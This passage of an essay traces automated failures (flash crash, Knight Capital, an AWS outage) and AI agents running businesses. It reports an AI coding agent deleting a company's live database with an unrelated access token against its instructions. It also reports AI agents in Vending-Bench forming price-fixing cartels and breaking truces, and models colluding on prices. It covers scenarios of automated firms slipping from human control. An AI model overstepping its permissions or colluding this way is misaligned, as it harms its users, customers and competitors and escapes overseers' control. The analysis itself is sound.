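Automation can also make faults easier to trace, because software can record every input and action with the time, whereas people often can't remember why they changed an order. If a log shows that 150 of 200 faults resulted from earlier ones, the estimate for R is 150/200, or 0.75. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* notes that this kind of estimate needs much less data than measuring cascade sizes directly. The log has to identify causes correctly, though, which is harder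 when agents influence each other through long written messages than when one program sends another a number.

Software can also weaken the argument for central control in Perrow's dilemma, because it can give every local agent the same complete, up-to-date view of the firm that head office has. That view will still be wrong if the records are faulty, so somebody may have to check the stock on the shelf.

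The largest advantage is that a program can isolate a fault in less than a second, by disconnecting the faulty agent, restoring last week's version or stopping payments above a limit. Isolation helps only if the rest of the firm can work without the disconnected part, which is why Perrow favoured dividing systems into modules that contain their own failures.

Making every program wait before it acts on another's output loosens the link between them, but it is a poor substitute for modules because the added delay can make a feedback loop unstable. Spare stock and cash absorb a fault without slowing the corrections. If the shop has a month's supply of coffee in the back room when its ordering software fails, the owner can switch the software off at once and take up to a month to find the mistake in the till.

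## Three automated failures traced step by step

Few firms have a month to respond when an automated system fails. The decisive events of the 2010 flash crash took seconds. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to respond in 2012, and Amazon's engineers worked through a night and a morning in 2025. Regulators or the company later published a detailed account of each failure.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

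On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their findings on 30 September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The staff traced the fall to one large sale. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment firm that wanted protection against falling share prices started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The same firm had earlier combined manual orders with software that did consider price and time, and its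 first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took 20 minutes. The comparison favours human involvement, although the market was also under unusual stress on 6 May.

High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-Mini, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. Trading volume rose although few new buyers had arrived, and the selling program responded by selling faster.

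This was positive feedback, so the arithmetic of cascades applies. Suppose each contract the program sold led to five further trades within the next minute. The program's sales and the trades they triggered would then equal 0.09 × 6, or 54%, of the previous minute's volume. Total trading would settle at 1/(1 − 0.54), or about 2.2 times its level without the program. With 11 further trades per contract, trading volume would keep growing.

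By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the remaining orders to buy it were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic check at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, because the next trades threatened to push the price beyond a preset range. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. According to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders and so led to the recovery. CME Group has an interest in saying so, and a single event can't prove it, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The pause interrupted the loop without removing the original fault, since the selling program kept running until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

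The pause in E-Mini trading also didn't extend to individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but orders went to other exchanges that had not slowed down and had fewer buyers. According to a separate CME Group paper on the incident, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-Mini trading had resumed. Such prices were possible because some dealers, who had to quote a price at all times, posted offers to buy at one cent that they never expected anyone to accept. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

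People therefore chose the program's settings beforehand and repaired some of the damage afterwards. During the crash, many trading firms' software stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the risk before restarting it. Pausing for this review was prudent for each firm, but it took buyers out of the market when sellers most needed them.

How much the large sale mattered remains in dispute. CME Group noted that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's trading in the E-Mini. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, though their trading made the swings larger. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with helping to push prices down by placing large orders and cancelling them. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this kind of manipulation the following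 year. The official 2010 findings had not mentioned him, although the investigators had access to the trading records, which shows that such an investigation can leave out a contributing cause.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

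Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. The count was the sensor in a feedback loop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Without the count, the function would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

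On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

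When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. Senior staff soon saw a large position growing in one account. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account also held positions from other sources. Their monitoring screen gave no alarms, did not show the limits on each account and lagged when trading was heavy.

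Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

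The account where the positions built up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to the router. The positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about one second. If the eventual loss also grew evenly, staff could have limited it to about $51 million by disconnecting the router after five minutes. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, so the missing safeguard did not require new technology.

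Staff ended the failure, but on balance they made it worse by overlooking the warnings and spreading the fault to the other servers. Knight's slower human supervision had also failed. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews examined existing controls but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the certificate the chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the market access rule.

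The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Either a colleague or a program that compared the code on the eight servers could have done this check. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and software to other companies. Its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order.

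Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. At AWS, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of DynamoDB's addresses, and three others, called Enactors, put the newest list into effect. The Enactors work independently, so that the system survives if one of them fails. Late on 19 October, they interacted as follows:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the list in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
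2. The Planner wrote many newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The delayed Enactor replaced this list with its own, which was now very old. It had checked the list's age only once, at the start.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up, which deleted the old list and with it every address in DynamoDB's main record for the region.

The empty record left the system in an inconsistent state that none of the Enactors could repair. As with the coffee shop's late deliveries, the measurement had been correct but was out of date by the time the action took effect. The race could happen only because AWS had installed several Enactors for safety, which fits Perrow's warning that safeguards create new combinations of faults.

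| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to the addresses |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary repairs bring back key internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses, but the software that manages servers becomes overloaded |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new requests and start restarting the overloaded machines |
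| 5:28 a.m. | New servers start again, but a backlog delays their network connections |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring software detects a fault in the load balancers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing working equipment |
| 10:36 a.m. | New servers start and connect normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Engineers fixed the original fault by restoring the addresses in about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours, with more than 80% of it coming after the fix.

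The overload at 2:25 a.m. occurred in EC2, the service that rents out servers. EC2's management software keeps a "lease" on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to maintain it. Leases had been expiring all night, and when the database returned, the software tried to renew so many that attempts expired before they could finish. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. Suppose the software can complete 100 renewals a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can finish 500 attempts before they expire. If it divides its time equally among 10,000, each gets a twentieth of the work it needs, so none succeeds. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, the engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted the machines, which cleared the queues.

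The next failure began with a misleading measurement. Load balancers spread traffic across servers, and an automatic system tests their equipment and removes any that seems faulty. That night it tested new servers before their network connections were ready, so it repeatedly removed healthy equipment that failed one test and restored it when it passed the next. The extra work slowed the testing system, which triggered a safeguard that removed more capacity. Service recovered when the engineers turned this safeguard off.

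The customer support website had a similar problem. AWS had designed it to bypass the system that holds account data if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system did respond, but with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

AWS's summary gives no figure for financial losses. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the outage disabled the messaging service Signal for hours and interrupted Amazon's video and music streaming. Some callers to companies that ran their call centres on AWS heard busy tones or silence. However, servers already running stayed healthy, and customers could still use any copies of their databases in other regions.

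The engineers clearly helped, and AWS does not describe any repair that made things worse, though this is the company's own account, without an outside investigation like the SEC's. The engineers also had an advantage over Knight's staff because most of the broken services stopped working, whereas Knight's router kept trading and adding to the loss while its staff worked out what to do.

Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. Its other planned changes included two automatic limits, one on how much capacity a load balancer can remove and one on the rate of incoming work when a queue grows too long.

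Some engineers now want AI agents to do this kind of repair work. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond to incidents first and call a person only when they encounter something new. Tane has founded a company based on the idea. Hochstein compares the proposal to automating a control system and expects strange failures, because agents are themselves extremely complex software. Under Tane's scheme, the EC2 overload would probably still have reached a person, because AWS had no procedure for it, but that person could have been asleep until the call came.

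### An AI agent deletes a company's database

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The case shows what an agent can do once it has access to a live business, although PocketOS was not a machine-run firm. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company, Railway, both published first-hand accounts.

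In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane gives the founder's version. The agent was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions told it not to take destructive actions unless the user asked, but nothing in Railway's system enforced this. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payments, calendars and e-mails.

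Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since applied the delay to both. The delay does little harm because it only postpones a deletion.

The two accounts differ on token permissions and backups. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's powers and that the backups had disappeared with the data. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, though customers could easily miss them, and that Railway also kept separate backups for disasters. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion.

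Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Abdelwahab argues that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and may make things worse. Knight's technicians are a counterexample, since they kept searching for the fault while the router traded.

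### What stopped each failure

| Failure | Duration | Damage | What ended it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the pause | Shares fell 5–6% and partly recovered; over 20,000 trades cancelled | An automatic five-second pause, for the E-Mini | Chose a program that ignored prices; cancelled trades later |
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Staff stopped the orders | Missed the warnings and spread the fault before stopping it |
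| AWS | About 14.5 hours | Many services disrupted; no official cost | Engineers, in several stages | Restored addresses, cleared queues and overrode a safeguard |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Three months of records unavailable for days | Nothing; the deletion finished | Reconstructed bookings and recovered the data |

People watching could not have stopped the PocketOS deletion unless the system had made the agent wait. The flash crash lasted longer, but its steepest fall took about 15 seconds and involved many firms at once. Knight's staff had enough time to act, but they had no clear alarm and no advance permission to disconnect the router. AWS's engineers had more time and could work on services that were mostly idle. So the value of human intervention depended both on how long people took to decide and on what the software did in the meantime.

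Automatic safeguards had mixed results too. The exchange's pause probably helped, but AWS's load-balancer safeguard removed working equipment because its measurements were wrong. A person had to recognise that the safeguard was causing the problem. This supports keeping someone available who can override the machines.

### Failures that nobody reported

These cases are not a fair sample, because people investigate failures that have already done a lot of damage. AWS promises to publish a summary only when a problem has a broad and significant effect on customers. Suppose automatic checks stop 990 of a company's 1,000 faults before anyone notices, and engineers end the other ten. If only those ten lead to reports, readers will see people ending every failure, even though software stopped 99% of the faults.

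Selection can also hide what people do well. A clerk who questions an order for 5,000 tins may prevent a large loss without anyone recording it. Knight's 97 e-mails appear in an official report only because nobody acted on them. If a technician had read the first one and updated the eighth server before 9:30, the SEC would have had no case to investigate.

Larger collections of incidents don't solve this problem. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. That would be almost one failure in 50 if agents had carried out 10,000 tasks, but about one in 530,000 if they had carried out 100 million. Neither rate would show how often people doing the same tasks cause damage. Records can also go out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant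 data loss, although Railway later recovered the data.

Companies occasionally announce that they have prevented a worse outcome. In December 2018, American share futures fell sharply as evening trading opened, and the exchange's software imposed several ten-second pauses. During the pauses, traders could still place orders at a stated price, but the exchange rejected orders to trade at whatever price was available. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) reported the exchange's view that the pauses had let buyers and sellers enter the market and so prevented a steeper fall. That may be true, but nobody can test it by rerunning the evening without the pauses.

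## Many automated firms together and who sets their aims

Knight Capital's and Amazon's failures each began with a fault inside one company. Automated firms can also go wrong together even when every program does what its owner intended, because one firm's output is another firm's input.

### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a copy, describes how he worked out the cause by repeatedly reloading the page to watch the prices change.

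Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it, so it had to charge more.

Either rule is harmless against a rival whose price is fixed. If bordeebook always charged $100, profnath would charge $99.83 every time. But when both rules run, each round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. With one round a day, the price rises by almost 27% daily and doubles about every three days. Bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57 when Eisen noticed the pattern. Eight rounds later, on 18 April, its price peaked at $23,698,655.93. Reaching that peak from $135 would take about 51 rounds.

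On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed with $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much. Eisen assumes that somebody had finally noticed. The delay did little harm, because a bookseller with an absurd price can at worst lose a sale.

Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its own rule, because the instability came from the product of the two multipliers. If three sellers followed each other in a ring, the product of all three multipliers would matter. A product below 1 isn't safe either. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25%, the product would have been 0.953, and both prices would have fallen by almost 5% a day towards zero.

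The pricing rules needed a fixed reference point outside the loop. If profnath had set its price halfway between a fixed $40 and bordeebook's price, the two prices would have settled at about $55 and $70, wherever they started. A ceiling of $500 in either program would have stopped the climb from $135 within about a week. Either fix takes one line of code and works without a person watching the prices, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

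### Prices that settle too high

Pricing programs can also be stable but settle on prices that are too high, even though nobody has told them to collude. The best-known evidence is a set of simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Their sellers were Q-learning programs, which try out prices, keep a running estimate of the long-run profit from each one, and increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), these programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also learned to punish a rival that undercut them and then return to the high price.

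Lee's own version of this market has four firms whose products cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price, at which no firm gains by changing its price alone, is 1.33 and earns each firm 0.08 a round. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. A firm that undercuts the others by charging 1.50 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if its rivals then drop to the competitive price, it earns 0.12 less per round than it did at the monopoly price, so after two rounds of punishment it has lost more than it gained by undercutting.

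*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) builds on the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory. It holds that silent collusion can last if and only if the firms are patient enough, meaning that they care enough about future profit. In Lee's market, customers pay 54% more at the monopoly price than at the competitive one, and the share who buy nothing rises from under 2% to 24%.

Researchers dispute whether Q-learning programs really coordinate. Some of the studies that Lee reviews attribute the high prices to programs that stopped experimenting too early. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested all 28 possible pairings of seven standard learning programs in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairings had ended at competitive prices.

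Evidence from real markets is harder to dismiss. Lee cites Assad and colleagues' 2024 study of German petrol stations. In local markets with only two firms, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The firms chose when to adopt the software, so something else may have changed at the same time, but that would not easily explain why margins rose only when both had adopted it.

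Language models need far fewer than ten million rounds. Lee gave each of the four firms a small, cheap model and told it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or rivals' strategies. Over 200 rounds, markets in which all four firms ran Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Gemini markets captured 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

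Mixing models did not, on average, restore competition. Mixtures that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, colluded more than the single-model markets they were built from. In mixed markets, Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it and took its customers. This complicates legal penalties, because a penalty for starting the price rise would fall on a firm that gained comparatively little from it, while a penalty based on profit would fall mainly on the firms that followed.

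How a firm connects its model to the market can also affect prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every round after reading the full record of past prices. Agents that read a summary and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. Even so, the result means that a regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

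### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Unlike Lee's agents, those in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, can talk to each other. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Andon Labs' founders, describes how several AI agents run competing vending machines, buy from the same suppliers, see each other's stock and exchange e-mails. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price-fixing cartel, which raised the price of bottled water to $3.

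Later models from the same developer, Anthropic, have gone in both directions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. (With so few runs, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude.)

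The sharpest change came in September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Its two rivals didn't collude either. Four games against two opponents are a small test, but they show that capable agents can compete without forming cartels.

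TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed similar deals, such as dividing up the products or setting minimum prices. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals.

The goal in a model's instructions strongly affects its behaviour. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that misconduct disappeared when the instructions said only ethical behaviour would count towards the score, and that models behaved more aggressively when told to care only about profit. Telling a model that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody made its behaviour worse.

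A supervisor inside the firm may not help here. A manager who checks the profit figures will see a successful cartel as good news, and human managers have formed plenty of cartels. The correction has to come from a feedback loop with a different target, such as one run by a competition authority. As Lee notes, competition law generally requires an agreement between firms. The e-mails between vending agents would be good evidence of one, but four programs that reach the same high price without communicating leave no comparable evidence.

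### Who chooses the target?

Control theory describes how well a loop reaches its target, but the target is set outside the equations. A cartel can hold its price as steadily as a competitive market does. In the coffee shop, the error halves every week whether the owner wants 100 tins on the shelf or 1,000, and it would do the same if the product were harmful.

Another loop can choose the target, as the yearly plan does for the reordering software, but then something has to choose the target of the yearly plan. However many loops are added, the top one has an aim that no feedback produced, and the mathematics doesn't require a person to set it. The argument for having people set it is the moral one that firms ought to serve human purposes. Anyone who accepts this has a good reason to keep people in charge of a firm's aims, though not to have them watch the firm in real time.

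A harder problem is that aims can shift without anyone choosing to change them. An owner who wants satisfied customers may tell an agent to maximise profit, because profit is easier to measure. Over longer periods, the firms that survive competition may be those with aims that no owner would have picked.

### An economy that needs people less

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, includes a fictional story about where this could lead. Management software first advises managers and then does their jobs. Fully automated companies work faster and more cheaply, and they prefer to deal with equally fast companies, so companies that keep their human staff fall behind. In time, automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply each other with everything they need, forming a closed loop that Critch and Russell call a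 "production web".

The firms' goals are a mix of profit, size, market share and status, which the software picked up by imitating human executives. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people. By the time the damage to farmland, water and air is obvious, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't agree on when or how to shut them down.

Every step in this story benefits whoever takes it, and the harm comes from all the steps together rather than from a mistake like the one at Knight Capital. The story shows that such an outcome is coherent, but gives little idea of how likely it is. Much depends on when the firms stop needing human customers.

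The production web is an extreme case of what Jan Kulveit and colleagues called "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They argue that economies and governments have looked after people partly because they needed people's work, spending and cooperation. If machines can supply these instead, human influence may gradually fade without any AI seizing power. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class such dangers as "systemic" and point out that they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

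Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, had already worked out an economic version. It starts from the earnings that all firms together keep for themselves:

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is the value of what firms produce, wL is wages, iK is payments to investors, δK is wear on equipment, and g is net taxes. Firms that keep more of their earnings can grow faster, so competition favours them. Except for wear on equipment, everything subtracted from F is paid to people or their governments. Better software can therefore help a firm grow by increasing its output or by reducing what it pays people.

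Suppose two firms of equal size both earn 10% a year on their capital. The first pays half of this to its owners and grows by 5% a year, while the second has no effective owners and grows by 10%. After 30 years, the second firm has 80% of their combined capital. Pueyo assumes extremely advanced technology and almost no political limits on markets, so the scenario is a limiting case rather than a forecast. It also assumes that engineers can give AI the goals they intend, so the danger comes entirely from competition.

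The amount firms sell to each other is a poor measure of this danger. A mine may sell only to a steelworks, which sells only to a maker of coffee machines, but all three exist because people want coffee. If people buy 10% fewer machines, orders fall by about 10% along the whole chain. But if 80% of all spending came from firms that used their retained earnings to expand regardless of what people bought, a 10% fall in consumer spending would reduce total spending by only 2%. Human wants would still affect the economy, but only a fifth as much as in the coffee example.

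### What could still correct the firms

Owners, customers, courts and prices currently put considerable pressure on firms to move back towards human purposes. The dispute is about whether that pressure would stay as strong if many firms were automated.

Owners can dismiss a board, replace its software or wind up the company. Many growing companies pay no dividends, and their owners are content because they can sell their shares at a profit. Low payouts therefore don't prove that owners have lost control, which weakens Pueyo's argument. Owners would lose control if they could no longer understand the company's reports, or if firms owned each other in a circle with no person among the owners.

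Customers can refuse to buy, which is fast and well-informed feedback because they can stop buying a shop's coffee without explaining why it is bad. This works only if customers have money and other sellers to choose from, and a cartel removes that choice.

Courts and regulators can do more than either, because a company's property and contracts exist only as long as the law enforces them. Critch and Russell propose regulation as the remedy, citing American food and drug regulation as a precedent, so their story supports outside oversight more than it supports a human manager in every firm. They also warn that oil and tobacco companies obstructed regulators for years, and automated companies might do this faster.

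Prices give even a fully automated firm a reason to save water when water is scarce. But markets respond to people's wants in proportion to the money they can spend. Some writers on advanced AI expect that even a tiny share of an enormously productive economy would make everyone rich. Pueyo replies that food could remain scarce if other uses compete for the same land and energy. For example, if the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of income falls from 60% to 6%, they have ten times as much money. But if food prices rise twentyfold, they can buy only half as much food as before.

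These replies are convincing for a single machine-run firm in today's economy, where people own the other firms and write the laws. They are weaker against a slow change in the whole economy, because each relies on human income, ownership or political power, and the argument is that these would decline. Keeping a person in each firm wouldn't be enough either. In Critch and Russell's story, the firms that insist on human workers go out of business, so a rule requiring a person in each firm would have to bind all competitors at once.

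### Could better computers replace dispersed judgement?

If prices can stop reflecting what people need, a sufficiently powerful computer might do better by planning production directly. Economists debated a version of this idea for much of the twentieth century. Friedrich Hayek held that no planner could gather the knowledge that millions of people use when they buy and sell. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, and later argued that a computer could solve the equations.

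Chile tried a more modest system, Cybersyn, between 1971 and 1973. Stafford Beer designed it to send production figures from state-owned factories to the capital by telex. Like his viable system model, it left each factory to deal with its own problems first. A military coup ended the project before anyone could judge it fairly. But the design was consistent with part of Hayek's argument, since it relied on people in the factories to know what was wrong.

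AI has revived the argument. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises a working paper in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that planners lack data more than computing power. In one example, 160 research teams used machine learning and unusually rich data to predict how the lives of certain families would turn out, and their models did only slightly better than chance. Sunstein accepts that AI can sometimes forecast better than people and can give useful ranges of probabilities. That may be enough for many decisions. A shop, for example, needs to know roughly how many people will buy coffee on Tuesday, not who they will be.

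Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, go further and argue that an AI planner would have to model the relevant thoughts of everyone in the world economy, as well as every other AI, including those AIs' models of one another. This requirement is too strong, since shops rarely run out of bread even though no firm models its customers' brains. Their point about other AIs is stronger, because nobody had predicted what the two booksellers' programs would do together, even though the programs were simple enough for Eisen to predict to five significant digits.

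The planning debate therefore gives only limited support to human supervision. Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind concerns supply, such as which machine is idle or which road is closed, and sensors and local software can increasingly report it. Knowledge of what people want is different, because people often discover it only when they have to choose between things at given prices. More computing power doesn't produce that information. A machine-run shop can collect it at the till without a human manager, as long as its customers can afford to buy and are free to shop elsewhere.

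## What happens when AI agents run businesses

A machine-run shop may be able to learn from its sales what customers want, but it still has to turn that information into good decisions. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether AI agents can do this, in simulated businesses and with real money.

### Five hundred days as chief executive

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests 16 AI models by putting each in charge of a fictional subscription software company. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the model's score is the cash the company holds after 500 simulated days. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Each week, the model can search 19 tables of company records and use 34 tools, for example to change prices, buy advertising, pay for research or negotiate with large customers.

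Feedback in this company is hidden, noisy and late. Each customer subscribes only if the product is good enough for its price, but the agent never sees how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. It has to infer both from cancellations, support requests and social media. Development and advertising cost money immediately and bring in revenue weeks later. When the agent makes a general improvement to the product, a competitor responds, and customers' expectations soon rise by 20% to 50% of that improvement. Improvements for a single group of customers are harder to copy.

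| Manager | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | None (one run) |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

The other 12 models all had less than $100,000 left after their best run, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

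The fixed rule uses no language model. It charges $12, $25 and $55 for three subscription plans. It concentrates on one group of customers, spending $6,000 a day on improvements for them and $750 a day on advertising. It adds or removes computing capacity based on recent use, and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule and kept the best, testing them all on the same random seed the agents faced, which fixes the simulator's chance events. The rule also chose where to advertise using a table of the best channels, and the agents couldn't see that table. So the result shows that a simple policy can do well in this market, but not that a fixed rule would beat an agent in a market that was new to both.

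Three runs per model are also too few to measure reliability. One bankruptcy in three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. And since all three runs used the same seed, the gap between $12.6 million and bankruptcy presumably came mostly from Fable 5's own choices. Ranking models by their best run favours erratic ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. (An investor who put $1 million into each of Sol's three runs would still have ended with $11.3 million.)

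Scores have also changed between versions of the test. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report from June, reported a best result of $47.1 million for Fable 5, with no bankruptcies in two runs.

Removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Chen and colleagues used for this experiment. The software around a model also affected its earnings. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less when they worked through their developers' own coding tools, where they took fewer actions per simulated day.

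A human supervisor might not have improved these results. In Fable 5's best run, the company's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 because it was investing in growth. At that rate it would have run out of money around day 80, so a cautious owner who watched only the bank balance might have stopped the most successful run of any agent. GPT-5.5 would have benefited from such an owner. Its company reached $6.58 million partway through one run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. A rule that stopped optional spending whenever cash fell to half its peak could have saved about $3 million of that $6.58 million, and would not have restricted Fable 5 on day 30. But it might have restricted Fable 5 later, because its company had several more large losses before recovering.

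### A year with a vending machine

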